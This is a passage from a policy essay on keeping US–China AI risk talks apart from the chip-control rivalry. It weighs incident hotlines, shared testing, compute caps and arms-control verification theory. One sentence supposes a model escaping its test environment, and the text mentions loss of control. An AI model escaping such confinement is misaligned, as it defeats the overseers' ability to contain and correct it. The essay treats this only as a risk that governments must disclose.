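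The exchange has serious problems. American officials would be helping China train more powerful models in order to make those models safer, and the deal would be worth making only if they could tell whether the safety measures were real. They might also make concessions to secure steps China would take anyway, such as keeping an AI system from starting a war. Once Washington had rewarded one safety measure, Beijing would have a reason to hold back the next until it was offered something in return.

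Supporters could reasonably reply that small safety measures need no concession in return, and that the exchange should be kept for large ones, such as a limit on training runs. The exchange would then be of little use to the SI Dialogue as it stands. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that the two countries might do better to start with something easier, such as farm trade, and build trust.

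### The suspicion of holding China back

Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt to stop their country from developing. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said that the United States had stretched the idea of national security too far and was "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries. If officials in Beijing believe this, they are likely to distrust American proposals to make AI safer by slowing it down. According to Stan, Beijing has already dismissed AI companies' own proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering.

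The suspicion is well founded with regard to the controls. The Bureau says openly that it wants to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models, and Moolenaar praised the rule because it would protect "America's lead in the AI race". The suspicion fits the safety talks less well. Washington has justified the controls mainly by military and intelligence risks and has not needed the talks as an excuse. The US trade representative said that chip controls did not come up at the May summit. Trump has also resisted guardrails on AI, which makes it less likely that he hoped to use them against China.

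The agenda for September's AI talks was more mixed. According to Pao, it was expected to include AI-directed cyberattacks and a proposal that laboratories in both countries share information about threats, but also American complaints that Chinese companies were copying American models, partly by training their own on the models' answers. A Chinese delegate could fairly have seen some of that as commercial competition.

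The suspicion matters more for some proposals than for others. A freeze on each country's share of computing power would keep the United States ahead, so China would have the same reason to refuse it as Germany had for refusing Churchill's pause in shipbuilding. An equal ceiling would favour China because the United States has more computing power to give up, so Washington would object. An agreement to report accidents would not change either country's share.

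The November rule could make a computing limit harder to discuss. It now requires data centres to identify customers that belong to Chinese groups, add up the computing power those customers use and apply to Washington if the total is too large. Any agreement to limit training runs would need similar records for both countries, but Chinese companies are first encountering such counting under a rule that does not apply to their American competitors.

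## Ways to keep AI risk talks separate from the wider rivalry

Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident-alert system to Chinese officials in New York in September 2026, and the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). It is easier to leave a subject off the agenda than to stop a quarrel about it from ending the talks. Researchers in both countries have suggested several ways to prevent this, most of which suit small agreements better than limits that would change which country is stronger.

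### A standing technical channel

Summits leave little time for technical detail. In *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026), a collection of analyses from the Washington think tank CSIS, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi judged that the May meeting had made little progress on AI, cyber operations or export controls.

One remedy is to leave the details to officials who meet on a fixed schedule. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Its members would agree on what counts as an incident, share information routinely, set up a warning procedure and review incidents afterwards.

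A fixed schedule helps because each meeting goes ahead unless somebody decides to cancel it. The officials who attend also have professional reasons to keep talking, as the American and Soviet navies did under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and few voters notice their meetings.

But Godek and Elmgren took the US–China talks on safety at sea as a model, and China cancelled those in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. A regular schedule and a narrow subject were evidently not enough to protect them. Godek and Elmgren also say both sides must see some value in meeting. An AI channel would probably survive the next crisis over Taiwan only if Beijing valued it more than it valued the maritime talks.

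The delegations may also arrive expecting different conversations. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) blames this mismatch for the failure at Geneva in 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Agreeing beforehand on who attends would help, but technical experts cannot make policy. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities have most of the knowledge but governments have the power to decide.

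### Accidents and misuse by third parties

The two governments could limit the talks to dangers that both want to avoid. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. The governments could, for example, identify critical infrastructure that needs protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.

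A small survey in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* supports this. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in AI safety or unofficial US–China talks to rate twelve topics by value and by the chance of progress. Nuclear risk, non-state actors, biosecurity controls on models, and chemical, biological and nuclear misuse all scored well on the two measures combined. The former officials were more pessimistic than the others and thought progress more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Kimmel, a former diplomat, found most of the participants through professional contacts, so the results are suggestive at best.

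Political disputes are less of a threat to talks that cover only the misuse of AI by third parties, because a terrorist with a biological weapon would be bad for both countries, whatever happens over Taiwan. Such talks could still fail if the rules affected one country's companies more than the other's. Strict rules to keep powerful models away from criminals would hurt Chinese companies more, because many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, while the leading American laboratories mostly keep theirs closed.

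Rules about the governments' own conduct are even harder. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge.

### Parallel steps without a treaty

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own AI safer for its own security, regardless of what the other did. The two countries would still talk, partly to learn from each other and partly so that neither assumed the other was ignoring the danger. Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably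 be worth sharing even with an adversary.

A political dispute would do little damage to talks limited to exchanging information. If Beijing walked out over Taiwan, American companies could keep testing their models, and the two countries would lose only that exchange.

The weakness of parallel steps is that each country does only what it already wants to do. Without signing any agreement to do so, Britain and Germany built fewer ships in 1912–14 than they might have, but Tirpitz could ask for more money every year. Sheehan accepts that parallel steps may not be enough.

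They may also be uneven. Singer, who also works at Carnegie, notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said were similar to his company's. But a Jewish World Review column cites figures from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, showing that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results with any release over the past year.

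### Scientists, companies and safety institutes

People outside government can often keep talking when officials cannot. Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of twelve unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe quiet meetings in Shanghai and Beijing where they looked for common ground on loss of control, the danger that people will be unable to stop or correct an AI system.

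No government has to be seen meeting its rival at such events, so there is less to cancel in protest. But governments can still make it hard for people to attend. Xiao says that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet than before and need to know that good-faith discussions won't make later travel harder. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries.

Unofficial talks cannot commit a government to anything. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, wrote that there is "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement". Companies also have their own interests, and American laboratories already accuse Chinese ones of copying their models.

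Government safety institutes combine technical skill with some official standing. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses using them to engage China without spreading American technology. How risky that is depends on the subject, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

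### A multilateral venue

A country offends more governments by walking out of a multilateral meeting than by cancelling a bilateral one. Neither Washington nor Beijing could therefore easily call off the United Nations forum on AI to punish the other. The forum will hold its second session in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

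The rivalry can still affect which forum each country supports. China has launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which some people in Washington see as a response to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. Trump has also rejected global regulation of AI. A large forum may also hinder disclosure, because a government that hesitates to tell one rival how a model escaped from its test environment will be even more reluctant to tell a hundred countries.

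### A promise to keep the line open

In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline. Kimmel recounts that the Chinese military did not connect the call.

The two governments could promise in advance to answer an AI incident line even if they had suspended everything else. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) draws on the Cold War for a model. Xiao would start more modestly, with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies that could develop into a formal crisis system.

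Nobody could enforce a promise to answer the telephone, and it would be hardest to keep when relations were at their worst. Two practical measures would help. Duty officers could have standing permission to answer, so that nobody had to ask a minister during a crisis. They could also exchange test messages every week, so that each government would quickly notice if the other stopped replying. But Beijing might still choose not to answer if it thought that silence made American forces more cautious.

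### Proof and secrecy

So far, neither country has had to prove very much. But if a limit affected relative power, secretly breaking it could bring a real advantage, so each government would want proof that the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the need for proof often prevents agreement, because inspectors may also see things that their own government could use against the country they are inspecting.

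The model has a monitoring state and a suspect state that might secretly arm. Suppose, with invented figures, that everything in dispute is worth 100. An arms race would waste 10 of this, leaving 50 for the monitoring state and 40 for the suspect. If the suspect armed secretly, it would get 70. Each year it can give up 1 to try, with a 20 percent chance of success.

An attempt is worth 5 to the suspect (20 percent of the extra 30, less 1). To discourage it, the monitoring state can offer a reward of at most 10, the amount a deal would save. The suspect loses this reward if the monitoring state detects its programme first, or if the programme succeeds, because the new weapons then become known. To offset the gain of 5, the chance of losing the reward must be at least 50 percent. Success accounts for 20 points of that, so detection must account for the other 30. The monitoring state must therefore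 detect at least 37.5 percent of the attempts that have not yet succeeded.

If satellites and spies can do this, no inspections are needed. Otherwise the suspect has to admit inspectors, and what they see may help the monitoring state in an arms race. The suspect could expel them and start arming, which is worth 45 to it (a 20 percent chance of 70 and an 80 percent chance of 40, less 1), so it won't accept less than 45 of the 100. That leaves at most 55 for the monitoring state. If the inspectors learned enough to make an arms race worth 60 to the monitoring state, no division of the 100 would satisfy both.

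Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. In practice, the risk that inspections will expose other secrets varies with the weapon. The battleship limits of 1922 needed no inspectors, because spies and newspapers could follow the building of such large ships. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed them, and in the early 1930s the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the INF talks, American negotiators devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

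*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) applies this reasoning to technologies with civilian uses. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian versions look alike, and a close look reveals more secrets when armed forces and businesses use the technology for many purposes. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 weapons technologies and found that agreements nearly always failed where both problems occurred, as with drones and cyber weapons. They call this combination the "dead zone". Nuclear technology has only the first problem, because a civilian reactor can conceal a weapons programme but reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Countries therefore accept inspectors there.

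Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because only the code may show whether a system is military or civilian, and a government that let others inspect the code might expose other weapons and products. They suggest regulating how countries behave instead of what they possess, but then other countries can respond to a violation only after it has done damage.

### Three possible deals

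The table applies these arguments to an incident channel, shared testing for dangerous capabilities and a cap on the computing power used to train a model.

| Deal | Effect on relative power | Evidence of compliance | Secrets at risk | Separate bargaining range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Very small | Whether warnings arrive | How a model failed | Yes |
| Shared testing methods | Small | Useful exchanges between experts | Knowledge that could help someone build a weapon | Probably |
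| Joint tests of unreleased models | Moderate | Access to the models | What each country's best models can do | Doubtful |
| Cap on training compute | Large | Chip counts and records of use | Algorithms, customers and military work | Unlikely for now |

Both countries would gain from a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and neither would gain much by secretly ignoring it. The American proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News. That should keep the number of warnings small, although each one would be sensitive. Both countries would benefit from such a deal even without any concession on Taiwan or chips. But as with the hotline in the earlier example, the gains are small enough that an angry government could give them up.

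The two countries could probably also agree on shared testing without settling their wider disputes, if they keep to general methods. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, considered this politically achievable because testing standards mostly concern civilian products. Singer suggests discussing how to organise red teams, groups of testers who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The experts would not reveal their prompts for extracting sensitive data, or specialist biological knowledge that might help someone build a weapon.

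The United States could gain from the exchange even though it has studied the safety of advanced models for longer. Sheehan points out that China has more experience of registering and testing models under national rules, and that its researchers may make future breakthroughs. Joint tests of unreleased models would be much harder to agree on, because they would show each country how far ahead or behind it was, which both governments want to hide.

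A cap on training compute would directly limit how powerful a model each country could build. The two governments would need to agree on each country's share and check what happened inside data centres that also serve businesses, intelligence agencies and armed forces.

Chips may be easier to monitor than the code Vaynman and Volpe discuss, because large data centres are hard to hide and use a great deal of electricity. Satellite images can show the building, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A cap would need a counterpart to the INF sensor that could measure how much computing power a training run used without revealing the model. An international body could also do the checking and report only whether each country had complied, provided both countries trusted it not to leak.

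Some researchers want the governments to start discussing limits anyway. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking Washington to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended a regular working group on the subject. The paper also noted that China's state broadcaster, CCTV, had said talks should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition and any rules should also bind American companies.

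Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September because "the Chinese won't pause". He may be right. Kimmel also doubts that China would accept a pause, since it is reluctant to offer transparency and appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while it has fewer weapons. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, replies that American officials should ask Beijing directly. Asking would take little effort, and even a no would be informative.

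### The case for a broader bargain

If no compute cap is acceptable to both countries on its own, concessions on other issues might make one acceptable. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) urged Trump to strike an "AI deal" with China and described competition over models and over the AI supply chain as parts of the same dangerous contest. The Washington Conference of 1921–22 gives some support to linking issues, since Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because it received a freeze on Pacific bases.

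Singer and Sheehan reject any exchange of chips for safety commitments. Singer calls a grand bargain "neither realistic nor desirable". Sheehan argues that making AI safe takes genuine, sustained effort, so a government that did it only as a concession would do it badly.

That is a strong objection to trading chips for better safety research, but it applies less to a cap, because a government can obey a numerical limit grudgingly. The Japanese navy disliked its 60 percent ratio but kept to the battleship limits for over a decade. The better objection to trading chips for a cap is that neither side could yet check whether the other was complying.

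AI risk talks may not have to wait for the rivalry to ease. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible both when international politics are tense and when conditions are better.

### Talks as leverage or cover

Sceptics in Washington worry that Beijing would use even narrow talks to its advantage. According to Kimmel, they argue that long negotiations delay American action while China gives up very little. China could also sign a statement about "secure and controllable" AI and interpret it as protecting its own industry and security from foreigners.

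NIPP (2026), a defence think tank that is sceptical of arms control, adds that Washington tends to protect an arms control process by overlooking violations. This concern is fair, particularly about separation, because a government determined to keep a channel open whatever happens elsewhere may also keep it open when the other side is abusing it. The two countries could reduce this risk by reviewing, after each incident, whether the warning about it was prompt and accurate.

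The AI talks do not seem to have kept Washington from restricting chips so far, since it issued its November rule just before the Shenzhen meeting. Xiao recommends avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This would make meetings calmer, but it would also make them conditional on American restraint over chips. If the two countries met often, Washington would rarely find an acceptable time to impose new restrictions.

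Some Chinese commentators suspect the opposite. According to Kimmel, a state media article accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favours discussing shared concerns and crisis channels without signing anything. The institute, a free-market think tank, fears that talks will drift towards enforceable limits on American companies and let other countries catch up. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty, which also began with talks, as a warning. That is an odd choice, since the treaty held back an expensive race in battleships until the mid-1930s. Some signed documents would also not limit what companies can build. For example, a written list of what each country must report would make an incident channel work better without necessarily restricting the models themselves.
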